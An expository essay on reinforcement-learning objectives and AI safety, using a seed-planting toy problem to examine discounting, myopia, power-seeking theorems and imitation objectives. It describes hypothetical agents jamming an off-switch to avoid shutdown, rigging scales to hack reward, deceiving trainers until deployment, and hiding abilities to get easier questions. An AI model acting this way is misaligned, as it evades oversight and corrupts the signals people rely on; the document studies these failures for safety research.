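# AI objectives that take account of long-term consequences without maximising discounted reward

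## Discounted reward and what it makes an agent care about

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it high rewards. A reward is a number the agent receives at each step. Developers use this method to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and large language models. The agent usually learns to maximise the sum of its present and future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. Maximising this sum makes the agent plan ahead, since an action that earns little now can lead to larger rewards later. It also gives the agent a reason to influence whatever affects its later rewards, including the people and machinery that provide them. Some researchers in AI safety, which aims to prevent AI systems from doing serious unintended harm, have therefore looked for objectives that make agents plan ahead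 without giving them this reason. They disagree about whether to start by making agents short-sighted.

### States, actions and the discounted sum

The field shares a basic vocabulary, and its standard textbook is Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A state s is the situation the agent is in, and an action a is something it can do there. Taking a in s yields a reward r(s, a) and leads to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of taking action a in state s. An episode is the run of steps from a starting state to a terminal state, which is a state that nothing follows. A problem is a Markov decision process (MDP) if it has this structure, in which what happens next depends only on the present state and action. Real agents often see only part of the state, so *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues,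 2018) lets the policy depend on the whole history of actions and observations instead.

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A reward t steps away enters the sum multiplied by γ to the power t, so the discounted reward is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts for 9 if it comes one step later and about 3.5 if it comes ten steps later. No reward drops out of the sum entirely when γ is above 0, but a common rule of thumb is that an agent effectively looks 1/(1−γ) steps ahead. It gives 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99. *Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs with Short Burn-In Time* (2023) calls this number the "effective horizon". At γ = 0 only the present reward counts, and researchers call such training myopic.

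The action value Qπ(s, a) is the discounted reward to expect from taking a in s and following the policy π afterwards. Write Q* for the action value under the best possible policy. It satisfies the Bellman optimality equation, here in the form found in *Privacy Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Population Processes* (2024):

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′)]

In words, an action's value is its immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the best action in the next state. An agent that already knows Q* can therefore behave optimally over the long run without planning, by taking the action with the highest value at each step. *Error whitening* (2026) describes such decisions as "greedy". The agent compares only the actions available now, but their values already include the discounted rewards expected later.

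### The seed problem

Suppose an agent in state A holds a seed. It can eat the seed, which gives a reward of 3 and ends the episode, or plant it, which gives a reward of 0 and leads to state B. In B it can harvest the crop, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, or tend it, which gives a reward of 0 and leaves the agent in B.

We can solve this by working backwards. Harvesting is worth 10. Tending is worth 10γ, because the best action after tending is to harvest. So for any γ below 1, the agent harvests as soon as it reaches B, and planting is worth 0 + 10γ. Eating is worth 3 for any γ.

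| γ | Value of eating | Value of planting | Choice in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | eat |
| 0.3 | 3 | 3 | either |
| 0.9 | 3 | 9 | plant |

Suppose the crop needed tending before it would yield anything. At γ = 0.9, the agent would still plant the seed if the crop needed ten rounds of tending, since planting would be worth about 3.1, but it would eat the seed if the crop needed eleven. At γ = 1, the agent might never harvest. Tending and harvesting both have the value 10, because postponing the harvest loses nothing, so an agent that always breaks the tie in favour of tending will tend for ever and collect nothing.

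### What the sum bundles together

An agent with γ = 0.9 plants the seed partly because the score for planting includes the later harvest. But this only requires a forecast of the harvest, which anyone could supply. If a farmer who knew the soil scored planting 9 and eating 3, an agent with γ = 0 that chose by the farmer's scores would also plant the seed.

With discounted reward, the agent has to learn the 9 for itself. It receives 0 for planting and 10 for harvesting, and the learning algorithm has to trace the 10 back to the earlier action that made it possible. This is the credit assignment problem, which also arises in working out which moves won a game of Go. Leike and colleagues consider it an advantage that the agent solves this problem, because the user then only has to judge outcomes, which they assume is easier for many tasks than producing the right behaviour. If the user supplies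 action values directly, the user has to solve the problem instead, and Leike and colleagues expect that such an agent will typically not become strongly superhuman.

Anyone who proposes to take the tracing away from the agent has to address this disadvantage. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a 37th move that top players first thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. A human scoring moves by their expected usefulness would not have scored it highly. But the process that finds good moves no human would have thought of can also find bad ones that score well, and in most tasks the reward is much less reliable than the rules of Go.

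An agent that maximises discounted reward does much more than prefer planting to eating. It takes whichever available course of action has the largest total. If the reward captures exactly what the designers want, maximising it does no harm. If it doesn't, the course with the largest total tends to be one where the reward differs from what the designers intended. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the example of an agent whose trainers wanted it to finish a boat race and rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the course. It learned to drive in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly.

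The discounted sum includes later effects, and maximising it requires the agent to learn which actions bring later reward and to make the total as high as possible. Designers who choose a discount factor γ near 1 get all three together. If they change only the weights, for instance by maximising average reward per step, the agent still has to learn which actions bring later reward, and it still maximises.

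### Incentives to control what comes later

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) give a way to state the safety worry exactly. They draw a decision problem as a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects, leading from the agent's decision, through the variables it influences, to the utility the agent maximises. A variable X carries an instrumental control incentive if, under every optimal policy, the decision could change expected utility through its influence on X alone. They prove that the graph allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision to X and on from X to utility.

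One example is a system that recommends posts and gets utility from clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks on. The system therefore has a control incentive over those opinions, and it may get more utility by making the user more emotional and so more predictable. An agent has no control incentive over a variable it affects if no path of arrows leads from that variable to utility.

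Discounted reward includes every later reward in the utility, and each later state affects some of those rewards. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2025) applies the graph test and finds, as expected, that at each step an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has a control incentive on every later state and reward until the episode ends.

Small changes to the seed problem show what this can involve. Suppose there is a probability of one half that an overseer switches the agent off after it plants, so that it never harvests. At γ = 0.9 the value of planting drops from 9 to 4.5. An action that plants the seed and also jams the switch brings the value back to 9, and the agent would give up any immediate reward smaller than 4.5 to take it. Or suppose that in A the agent has a further action, "rig", which gives no immediate reward, plants the seed and tampers with the scales, so that the harvest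 registers as 20 when it is really 10. Rigging is worth 18, while planting without tampering is worth 9. Farquhar and colleagues would class this as multi-step reward hacking, in which the agent gets a high reward for undesired behaviour through a combination of steps, none of which would be enough alone. At γ = 0 jamming and rigging are both worth 0, because neither gives an immediate reward, while eating gives 3.

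The reward function in these variants contains no term for switches or scales. They matter to the agent only because they affect whether it gets a later reward, and many other things do too. This is the reasoning behind the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that some means are useful for nearly any end. Following Nick Bostrom and Steve Omohundro, Carlsmith lists self-preservation, keeping one's objectives unchanged, better cognitive abilities, better technology and more resources. He cites an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide and seek in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders earned reward only for staying unseen and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders learned to move boxes and lock them in place to keep the seekers out of their room, the seekers learned to get in by moving a ramp, and the hiders then learned to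 lock the ramp in the room with them first. Nobody was trying to discourage this, and Carlsmith thinks the experimenters probably wanted to see whether tool use would emerge. He also argues that longer horizons strengthen the incentive to pursue such means, because they leave more time to gain power and use it, and because they justify temporary sacrifices, such as behaving well until one's designers decide to deploy the system.

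*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves some theorems about how general this pattern is. It defines the power of a state, roughly, as how well an agent starting there could do on average across many different reward functions. If every state has a random reward between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in a shutdown state gets a single draw, so the power of that state is 1/2. An agent that can either stay where it is or move to a second state and remain there gets the better of two draws, so the power of its starting state is 2/3. Under certain symmetries in the environment, if the options one action leads to include a copy of those another action leads to, the first action is optimal for at least as many ways of assigning the rewards to the states. Agents that maximise average reward tend, in the same sense, to avoid shutdown. The paper conjectures, but does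 not prove, that optimal policies at γ near 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner notes that the discount factor affects which power an optimal policy gathers, since greedier policies may tend towards power that is useful soon and patient ones towards power that is useful late.

### From the objective to the trained system

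All of this concerns what an objective favours, which an actual agent may not pursue. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the literature too readily infers that agents will pursue whatever their objectives favour. He points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he still wouldn't rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he values other things too. To support a forecast of catastrophe, one would have to show that agents will want power enough to disempower humanity for it.

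He raises three objections to the theorems. First, showing that an agent intent on disempowering people would resist shutdown does not show that an agent would have that intention. Second, the counting of options is fragile. If the single shutdown state is replaced with a large network of harmless states, in which the agent only does something trivial such as counting sheep, then by the same theorem going there becomes the favoured option. Either this is a very easy way to remove the danger, or a capable agent would treat the network much like a single shutdown state, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to its behaviour. Third, an agent acts on the rewards it has, whereas the theorems count reassignments of those rewards that its training might never have come close to producing.

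These objections considerably weaken the inference from "most reward functions" to "most agents we are likely to build". They affect the rigged-scales example much less, because it doesn't depend on counting reward functions. Given that example's reward and γ = 0.9, an agent that really does maximise discounted reward would rig the scales, because rigging is worth 18 and planting is worth 9.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that the agent really does maximise discounted reward. Training selects policies that score well, and a policy can score well without aiming at the score. Carlsmith describes a system trained to reach the exit of a maze, where a green arrow marks the exit in every training example. The system may learn to look for green arrows instead of exits. A network trained on discounted reward might likewise never try rigging the scales in training, and so never learn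 that doing so increases its reward. Conversely, Farquhar and colleagues warn that removing an incentive from training does not guarantee that the agent will never act as though it had one. Still, reinforcement learning is designed to move policies towards the optimum, so the better the training works, the more it matters what the optimal policy does.

In the seed problem, a designer would want an agent that plants the seed and has no motive to rig the scales. Setting γ to 0 removes that motive, but the agent then eats the seed instead of planting it. Can an objective give weight to long-term effects without leaving the agent to discover for itself which actions bring later reward, and without having it maximise total discounted reward?

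## Myopia as a safety property, and the case that it is the wrong frame

Since about 2019, several safety researchers have asked whether it is worth giving up the benefits of long-term planning to remove an AI's motive to deceive the people training it. They call the property they want myopia. A myopic agent never gives up reward now for reward later, so they hope it will have no reason to deceive its trainers, since that kind of deception brings reward only later. Critics reply that such an agent might deceive them anyway and would be of little use. Some add that the word "myopia" describes the wrong property.

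### What "myopia" means

Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger (2021), in *Open Problems with Myopia*, call an agent "time-limited myopic" if it has a time discount rate of zero. They mean that γ = 0. (Economists use the same phrase for the opposite case, an agent that doesn't discount the future at all.)

Xu and Hubinger distinguish myopic training, which reinforces each action only with feedback on that action, from myopic cognition, a property of a trained agent that does not choose actions for the sake of their later consequences. Developers can set γ in training, but Xu and Hubinger want the trained agent to have myopic cognition. They think myopic training might produce it but isn't enough to guarantee it, and they admit that it is still unclear exactly what myopic cognition is. They also separate "reward", which the training environment gives the agent, from "utility", which the agent is internally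 trying to maximise.

"Myopia" is also ambiguous about how much the agent ignores. The agent may ignore everything after the current step (per-step myopia) or everything after the current episode (per-episode myopia). A chess program whose only objective is to win the current game is myopic per episode, even if it plans twenty moves ahead.

In a series of posts, Abram Demski tried to define myopia in general. His broad definition counts an agent as myopic if its decisions at different times disagree about the relative weights of rewards. Let wₙ(i) be the weight that an agent's nth decision gives to the ith reward. With ordinary discounting, wₙ(i) = γⁱ⁻ⁿ for present and later rewards. The ratio between the weights of two later rewards then stays the same as they come closer, so the agent at step 10 still agrees with the plans it made at step 0. Economists call such preferences dynamically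 consistent.

Suppose that a reward k steps away has the weight 1/(1 + k), and that the agent can have either 10 at step 10 or 16 at step 15. At step 0 the 10 is worth 10/11, or about 0.91, and the 16 is worth 16/16, or 1, so the agent plans to wait for the 16. At step 10 the 10 is worth 10 and the 16 is worth only about 2.7, so it takes the 10. This agent is myopic in the broad sense, but it looks fifteen steps ahead, and at step 0 it would give up some reward to commit itself to waiting, so it won't reassure anyone worried about long-range scheming. Demski's narrower notion, absolute myopia, is closer to what they want, because each decision gives weight 1 to the next reward and 0 to all the others. In a later post, *Myopia Mythology*, he describes myopia as "a cluster of things" that people are trying to turn into a research programme.

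### Why a myopic agent might not deceive

Suppose a model in training has acquired aims that its developers would correct if they noticed them. If it acts on those aims now, the developers see what it is doing and retrain it. It can instead behave well until they deploy it and act on its aims then, which researchers call deceptive alignment, or scheming. This requires the agent to give up something now to gain something later, and an agent with a discount factor of γ = 0 doesn't do that because it gives no weight to future reward.

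*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021) includes a toy model in which an agent chooses when to defect. An overseer watches the agent during its training steps but not during the deployment steps that follow. Defecting in training earns 1 and ends the run, while defecting in deployment earns 4. The designers want an agent that defects at the first opportunity, because then they catch it. So myopia could be useful even if it didn't improve an agent's aims, since a myopic agent would reveal bad aims while somebody was still watching.

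The post argues against simply forbidding deception, because nobody has a good enough definition of it and overseers may be unable to spot it in a system cleverer than they are. Similarly, a painter can copy an obscure picture more easily than a judge can find the original. The post therefore proposes to "overapproximate" deception by ruling out a broader class of behaviour that includes deception along with some harmless conduct. Deception that is hard to notice usually takes foresight and planning, so an agent that does not plan ahead should be incapable of it.

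Xu and Hubinger's standard example is an agent that imitates a human one step at a time. A far-sighted imitator might give someone a simple plan now because a person following a simple plan will be easier to imitate later. A myopic imitator would gain nothing from this. They don't claim that it would be safe in every other respect. If it watched people buying paperclips and concluded that humans acquire paperclips, it might convert the universe into paperclips. They want myopia to keep the agent from working against its trainers, and they leave its mistakes to other methods.

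### An agent with γ = 0 may still hold back

The case for myopia assumes that an agent which counts only present reward will never give any of it up to benefit a later step. Xu and Hubinger challenge this assumption with an example in which an agent can press a button to get +1 in this episode and −10 in the next, or refrain and get 0. An agent that counted the next episode with weight γ would refrain if γ were above 0.1. Refraining gives up present reward for later reward, so it stands for deception in this example, and Xu and Hubinger want agents that reliably press.

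It looks as if an agent with γ = 0 has to press. But this agent has a predecessor, whose choice affects the reward it gets today:

| | Predecessor pressed | Predecessor refrained |
|---|---|---|
| Agent presses | −9 | +1 |
| Agent refrains | −10 | 0 |

Pressing is better by 1 point in each column. However, the predecessor was much the same program facing the same choice, so it probably reasoned in the same way. If the two choices always match, only two cells of the table can occur, and the agent gets −9 if it presses and 0 if it refrains. An agent that cares only about the present episode then has a reason to refrain, worth 9 points of reward. Reasoning from the similarity between one's own choice and other people's is called superrationality.

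Refraining can be better even if the predecessor does not always make the same choice as the agent. If the predecessor makes the same choice with probability p, and the agent treats its own choice as evidence about the predecessor's, then pressing has an expected reward of 1 − 10p and refraining has −10(1 − p). Refraining is therefore better when p is above 0.55.

In a real training run, agents at different steps would have to offer each other some benefit other than points. Xu and Hubinger suggest that one such benefit could be existence, since a model that fails to deceive might have its parameters changed greatly. Another could be deployment, which is unlikely for any one version of the model but might be very valuable to it.

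Uncertainty about time has a similar effect. Suppose pressing the button takes 10 from every agent after step 1000. An agent that gives probability q to being past that point expects 1 − 10q from pressing, so it refrains if q is above 10%. If it is actually at step 5, it gives up a reward of 1 and its successors benefit, even though it cares only about its own present reward. Xu and Hubinger compare this with John Rawls's veil of ignorance, where selfish people choose fair arrangements because they don't know who they will be. By the same reasoning, a model that can't tell training from deployment might deceive its trainers.

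They give a simpler example with two players, Alice and Bob, who each care only about their own immediate payoff. If both cooperate, each gets 1, and if both defect, each gets −1. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other gets −1. Alice never does worse by defecting than by cooperating. But if there is an even chance that the game swaps their actions before paying out, each player expects 0.5 when one cooperates and the other defects. Alice then expects 1 from cooperating and 0.5 from defecting if Bob cooperates, and 0.5 from cooperating and −1 from defecting if Bob defects. The possibility of a swap therefore makes her cooperate, even though she still cares only about her own immediate payoff.

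Xu and Hubinger's last puzzle of this kind gives an agent two buttons. STOP ends the environment and gives the agent a reward of 1. DEFERENCE takes 1 from the agent and gives 10 to the previous episode's agent. STOP seems the better choice for an agent that already exists. But the agent might be a simulation that its past self is running to decide whether to let it exist, in which case deferring improves its chances of existing. Decision theorists call this a counterfactual mugging. Xu and Hubinger worry that a deployed model might defer to the values of its earlier versions for this reason.

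Xu and Hubinger think these agents fail because they are "too smart", and propose a "dumb decision theory" instead. An agent that used it would defect against copies of itself, cheat on deals with itself at other time steps, and refuse counterfactual muggings. It would always think it knew who it was, and would never turn itself into another kind of agent or build one. Causal decision theory, which judges an act only by what the act causes, has several of these properties. A causal agent compares the two rows of the table within each column, so it presses the button. Xu and Hubinger object that causal agents do worse than others on many such problems and would therefore rewrite themselves. But rewriting itself seems to make sense only for an agent that cares about the problems it will meet later, so it is less clear why a causal agent with γ = 0 would do it.

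Two commenters on the post disagreed about its prospects. One felt "a sense of doom" at the idea of controlling very capable systems by keeping them dumb in selected ways, and pointed out that an agent can be certain who it is and still be certain that it lives in a simulation, so designers would have to instil a much more specific belief. The other thought that current training already achieves much of the aim, because policy-gradient methods, which strengthen actions that earn more than expected, teach reward-seeking agents to defect in such problems if they meet them in training. As the table shows, pressing earns 1 more than refraining whatever the predecessor did, so the training strengthens pressing. A method that compared whole policies by their total reward would favour refraining, since always pressing averages about −9 per episode and always refraining gets 0.

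This is probably the best reply to the button example. It makes the outcome depend on how training assigns credit, which developers can choose. But the second reader was still concerned about agents that are unsure where they are, and thought an agent that reasoned at length might end up acting on long-term values. Both sides rely on thought experiments about agents that reason well about their own copies. These show that γ = 0 gives no guarantee, but are little help in estimating how often it would fail.

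Myopia can also fail to make an agent safe without any unusual reasoning on the agent's part. A perfectly myopic agent could carry out any sequence of actions, because there is always a utility function that gives 1 to each action in the sequence and 0 to anything else, and the agent could maximise that function one step at a time. Its only aim at each step might be not to press the button. So knowing that an agent is myopic is never enough to show that it is safe. Xu and Hubinger expect this to matter little in practice, because a model would have to acquire an aim such as doing well in training. Such an aim is more complicated than most of the objectives developers train on, and Xu and Hubinger don't expect a series of small improvements to produce it.

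Some harmful actions also bring immediate reward. A myopic agent that seeks an overseer's approval has a reason to alter the overseer's brain chemistry if it can do so within the current time step.

The LCDT post notes that a short but nonzero time limit has to be long enough for the agent to be useful and short enough to prevent deception, and that nobody knows how to estimate it. In *Myopia Mythology*, Demski argues that the most dangerous agents are in the middle of the range. They are "dangerously shortsighted", willing to burn the planet for a quick gain, and might see far enough ahead to take over the world but not far enough to run it well. He thinks extremely myopic systems are safe because they don't care about the future and so won't resist modification. He also thinks extremely far-sighted agents would merge into a collective that serves the common good, though not necessarily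 humanity's. He calls the post "more crazy" than his earlier ones, and the claim about far-sighted agents is very speculative. The worry about the middle is easier to accept, because a sufficiently capable system could do a lot of damage in an afternoon.

A short-sighted agent may also be easy to bribe. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers models whose main goal is to score well on whatever measure their training uses. Such models are often easy to satisfy, which makes them easy to manage, but people or AI systems trying to seize power could satisfy them too. The models might even respond to incentives from outsiders without access to the AI project.

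### What people want from AI comes later

Even if none of this happened and developers could build a reliably myopic agent, people might not want it. People want to use AI for goals such as making their company as profitable as possible in a year, and in his later report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith expects strong pressure to train systems that pursue such goals. Less ambitious uses also require concern for long-term consequences. A lab that trains a model not to help build bombs wants it to refuse even if the bomb won't go off for ten years, and users don't want an assistant to finish a small job today in a way that poisons the drinking water in a century.

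Some researchers think present training already ignores such delayed effects. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google, use "myopia" to criticise training that doesn't look far enough ahead, whereas Xu and Hubinger fear an agent that looks too far ahead. Developers tune chatbots largely on people's ratings and comparisons of single responses. This assumes that what users prefer in the moment will be good for them and for society over time.

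Denton and colleagues collect evidence against that assumption on thinking, relationships, emotional life, and people's sense of identity and agency. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists who used AI, in which early gains in productivity came with a gradual loss of expertise. They also cite research suggesting that flattering chatbots make people less willing to repair a relationship after a conflict. They want developers to use signals that cover whole conversations, months and years. These signals are hard to get because users have many other influences in their lives and the results usually arrive after a model is finished. Using them also risks paternalism, since somebody has to decide whose idea of well-being counts. Denton and colleagues review other people's findings and don't test a training method or treat training as the only cause of these harms, but they make a reasonable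 case that feedback on single responses misses effects that matter.

Carlsmith's reply in defence of short-term goals starts with the work he most wants AI to do, which is AI safety research. A model can write a paper, run a brief experiment, look for bugs or try to break a security system under fairly quick supervision, and none of this seems to him to require especially long-term goals. People could judge the long-term effects of the model's proposals themselves, or use other means to prevent bad ones.

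Carlsmith then takes a harder case. Suppose you want to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, and have no idea how. You have an AI that could work out a plan, but it cares only about the reward you give for the next steps it suggests, and it can't seize control of that reward. If you can recognise good next steps, its best way to get reward may be to suggest steps that lead to the billion. It uses a great deal of foresight in its suggestions, but only to get a reward today. Carlsmith adds that if the AI could persuade you to reward bad plans, you would get plans that look good and don't work, which is better than getting plans for a takeover.

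Carlsmith is responding to an argument he associates with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They think making the world safe may require a large, long-range task that people can't do themselves, and may therefore require a superhuman AI that optimises for long-term goals. Carlsmith thinks this argument neglects the difference between producing a good plan and checking one. The farmer who gives planting a score of 9 and eating a score of 3 illustrates his point, since an agent that cares only about the score will plant.

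This approach then depends on people being able to check the model's work. Carlsmith grants that some necessary tasks may be too hard for people even to supervise, and that developers may lack enough control over a model's goals to keep them short-term. He also agrees that someone could fairly easily turn a model with short-term goals into a dangerous long-term optimiser. He accepts that training directly on long-term goals might work better, and expects that people may well do it anyway.

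Two further problems suggest that the drawbacks could be considerable. Xu and Hubinger, adapting an example from Richard Ngo, imagine an agent that plans to write a novel full of pro-AI propaganda. The propaganda may win the overseer's approval if the overseer reads it, but the effects of publishing the novel are harder to predict without reading it. An overseer who disapproves whenever in doubt will limit the agent to actions whose benefits are immediate and easy to explain. A reader commenting on *Myopia Mythology* also objected that a bureaucracy of apathetic rule-followers has its own problems, and that officials with enough initiative to make exceptions are sometimes preferable.

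Long-range forecasting is a particularly difficult case because nobody can check the answer for months. Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting* (2026) describes a model whose trainers had always had another model grade its distant forecasts immediately. Asked for a three-month forecast, it gave reasoning that would score well that day, although it was largely capable of forecasting well. The proposed remedy is a chain of short forecasts. In January the model predicts what it will forecast in February, and its February forecast determines the January reward. In February it predicts its March forecast, and only the last forecast in the chain is scored against the actual result. If each forecast is the model's best estimate of the next one, the January forecast is also its best estimate of the result.

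The chain resembles the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state depends on the estimated value of the next. It also has the button problem. If a model predicted 50% every month, every forecast except the last would match the next one perfectly. A model that reasons causally would not do this, because the last forecast has to match the facts, so the one before it has to match an honest forecast, and so on back to January. But models that expected their successors to reason as they did might settle on 50% and give up only the last reward.

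The need for useful agents doesn't completely rule out myopia. A myopic agent can do work that serves long-term goals if someone else supplies a good judgement of the work's later effects, although this is harder when the judgement takes months or when seeing the work corrupts the judge. But it is odd to call the whole arrangement myopic, since it takes those later effects into account.

### How far off an effect lies

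The seed problem shows that time is a poor way to separate good planning from bad. Planting is worth 10γ, and rigging the scales to double the registered harvest is worth 20γ, so discounting reduces both values by the same factor.

| γ | Eat | Plant | Rig | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | eat |
| 0.1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | eat |
| 0.2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | rig |
| 0.9 | 3 | 9 | 18 | rig |

No value of γ makes the agent plant honestly. It eats the seed when γ is below 0.15 and rigs the scales when γ is higher. Ignoring everything after a fixed number of steps doesn't help either, since the honest harvest and the false one arrive at the same step. The designer objects to rigging because the agent's choice should depend on the crop rather than the scales, not because the reward comes late. Altering an overseer's brain chemistry is also objectionable, however soon it produces reward. On this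 view, safety depends on which effects may influence the agent's choice, and their distance in time is at best a rough guide to that.

Commenters on the LCDT post disagreed about whether to call its agent myopic. An LCDT agent plans as if its actions had no influence on the decisions of other agents, including its own future self. The post acknowledges that such an agent can still think about the long term when no other agent comes between its action and the result. For example, it might start building a paperclip factory if it expected to continue the work later. One reader found it odd to call this myopia, since the agent still plans for its future impact on everything except other agents. A defender of the post replied that the aim is to make the agent just myopic enough not to deceive, and suggested "selective myopia" or "agent myopia" instead. The reader thought these terms were better,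 but still found "myopia" "basically misleading" and recommended starting again.

The original frame has some merit, because developers can set the discount factor, a single number, without understanding how the agent models the world. To exclude only chosen effects, they have to identify them first, and according to the LCDT post, LCDT's guarantees disappear if the agent's world model doesn't mark which parts are agents. Setting γ to 0 also removes the incentive to bring about later effects that nobody thought to list. These are good reasons to use myopic training as a tool, but they don't show that designers want myopia itself, since most would be glad to have an agent that planted seeds for a later harvest.

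The choice of word matters when people look for remedies. Suppose a developer agreed with Denton and colleagues and added each user's well-being six months from now to a discounted sum of rewards. The model would then have a control incentive over whatever measured that well-being, as the click-driven recommender system has over its users' opinions. Denton and colleagues describe how recommender platforms moved from counting clicks to long-term measures such as retention, which often did nothing about addiction and echo chambers, or made them worse. The developer could instead ask today's raters to mark down any reply they expected to harm the user over six months. This remedy also takes account of long-term consequences, but if the reward depended only on that rating, the model would gain nothing from influencing the user's later state.

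Hubinger had already reached a similar conclusion in his reply to Demski's definitions. He thought even absolute myopia was insufficient, partly because an absolutely myopic agent could still manipulate the world through self-fulfilling prophecies. He wanted an agent whose objective concerned only its own output, not the output's effects.

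## Objectives over actions and objectives over outcomes

Hubinger contrasted objectives about an agent's output with objectives about the state of the world or about the agent's own experience. He thought an agent that cares about the state of the world too easily becomes fully goal-directed. An agent that cares about its own experience might gather resources to run simulations of itself having the experience it likes. But he thought an agent that never considers how its output will affect the world might be safe.

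There are two kinds of objective. An objective over outcomes scores the states of the world that an agent's actions bring about, including the agent's own experience. An objective over actions scores what the agent does, by a standard that doesn't depend on what happens as a result.

For the second kind, "output" has to mean the answer that the agent's code returns, considered as a piece of mathematics. An agent that instead wanted certain memory cells to hold a certain pattern would care about a very small part of the world, and it might guard those cells against anyone who could change them. Hubinger's own example, an agent that makes the best prediction it can, is a borderline case because its score may depend on whether the prediction comes true, and the prediction can affect that. For example, predicting that a bank will fail can make it fail. Hubinger wasn't very worried about such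 self-fulfilling prophecies as long as the agent wasn't choosing among them for some hidden purpose.

### A fuller classification

Xu and Hubinger's *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* (2021) starts by drawing what it calls a Cartesian boundary between an agent and its environment. Actions cross the boundary outwards and observations cross it inwards. The environment's states are outside it, and the agent's internal states, such as memories, are inside. An agent can value any of these four things.

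| What the agent values | Example |
|---|---|
| States of the environment | A machine that wants as many paperclips as possible |
| Observations | A bot that wants to build itself a perfect virtual reality |
| Internal states | A bot that cares only about being happy |
| Actions | A bot that just wants to twitch |

People often mix these. A utilitarian who also refuses to break promises values both states of the environment and actions.

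An agent that values actions can still have a motive to interfere with the future, depending on its discount factor. Suppose an agent gets 1 point each time it acts as its standard requires, and it adds up its points with γ = 0.9. If it runs for ever, it can expect 10 points. Now suppose somebody is about to switch it off. Acting correctly one last time earns 1 point, while misbehaving to stay switched on earns 0 now and later points worth 9, so the agent misbehaves. At γ = 0 the later points count for nothing, so it acts correctly. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* makes the same point about agents that maximise total approval, and concludes that safe agents may need myopia as well.

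### How an imitator can act for the long term

The twitching bot is harmless but useless. An agent that values actions becomes useful when the action it values depends on the situation. Suppose an agent wants only to do what a particular farmer would tell it to do. Asked about the seed, the farmer thinks about the soil and the harvest and says to plant it. The agent may have to think about soil and harvests too, but only to work out what she would say. If matching her answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, then planting scores 1 whether the crop thrives or dies. No path of arrows leads from the harvest or the scales to the agent's score, so the agent has no control incentive over either.

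One farmer may not know enough, so Hubinger's usual example is a larger arrangement called HCH ("humans consulting HCH"). A person answers a question with the help of assistants, each of whom is a person with assistants of their own. With ten assistants per person and six levels of assistants, a single answer would take the work of more than a million people. Nobody could run this, but an AI might be able to predict its answer, using any shortcuts it found.

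An agent that cares only about matching HCH can still have a reason to hide its abilities, depending on how the designers score the match. Suppose they score its whole policy by its average distance from HCH over the questions people are likely to ask. People ask a system harder questions when it seems able to answer them, so an agent that pretended to be stupid would get easy questions and a better average. Xu and Hubinger call this the input distribution problem. Like the button problem, it arises when an agent thinks of itself as choosing for all its copies at once. They propose an agent that takes the current question as given and scores only its answer to that question. They say they are confused about whether this differs from an ordinary agent that values combinations of internal states and actions.

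Xu and Hubinger measure the agent's distance from HCH with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which can overlook rare catastrophes. It averages log(p/q) over HCH's possible answers, where p is the probability that HCH gives an answer and q is the probability that the agent does. Suppose the agent copies HCH perfectly 99.9% of the time and otherwise does something HCH would never do. Its divergence is −log 0.999, or about 0.001, where a perfect copy would score 0. The score is the same even if the agent's rare deviation is catastrophic. Xu and Hubinger point out this flaw and leave the search for a better measure open.

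### Scoring actions by their expected outcomes

Demski raised the most important objection to Hubinger's distinction, which is that any goal about outcomes can be turned into a goal about actions by scoring each action by its expected value under the old goal. In the seed problem at γ = 0.9, these scores are the action values of 3 for eating, 9 for planting and 18 for rigging the scales. An agent that chose the action with the highest score, without considering what happens afterwards, would rig the scales, as an agent that maximises discounted reward does.

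Demski assumed that Hubinger wanted only simple functions of the output, which might exclude such cases. Hubinger replied that the function must not "go through the consequences" of the output, and that simplicity wasn't quite the right test.

This excludes an agent that works out the 18 by predicting what the scales will register. An agent that reads the 18 from a list somebody else wrote is a less clear case. That agent never looks at consequences, and its score for rigging would still be 18 if the scales broke the next day. It therefore has no control incentive over the scales, but it still rigs them, because it is carrying out the plan of whoever wrote the list, and that person cared about what the scales would register.

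Designers also have to choose the standard an imitator is scored against. If they choose HCH, they do so because they expect its answers to have good consequences. Hubinger's reply still works if they choose HCH beforehand and stick to it, because the results of the agent's action then can't change its score.

An objective over actions works less well if the designers revise the standard after seeing the results. Suppose they try out ten farmers, each with an agent that imitates them, and keep the farmer whose agent registers the largest harvest. Nine farmers recommend honest planting, and their agents each register a harvest of 10. The tenth recommends rigging the scales, and that agent registers 20, so the designers keep the tenth farmer.

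| Standard | Eat | Plant | Rig | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action values at γ = 0.9 | 3 | 9 | 18 | rig |
| Match an honest farmer | 0 | 1 | 0 | plant |
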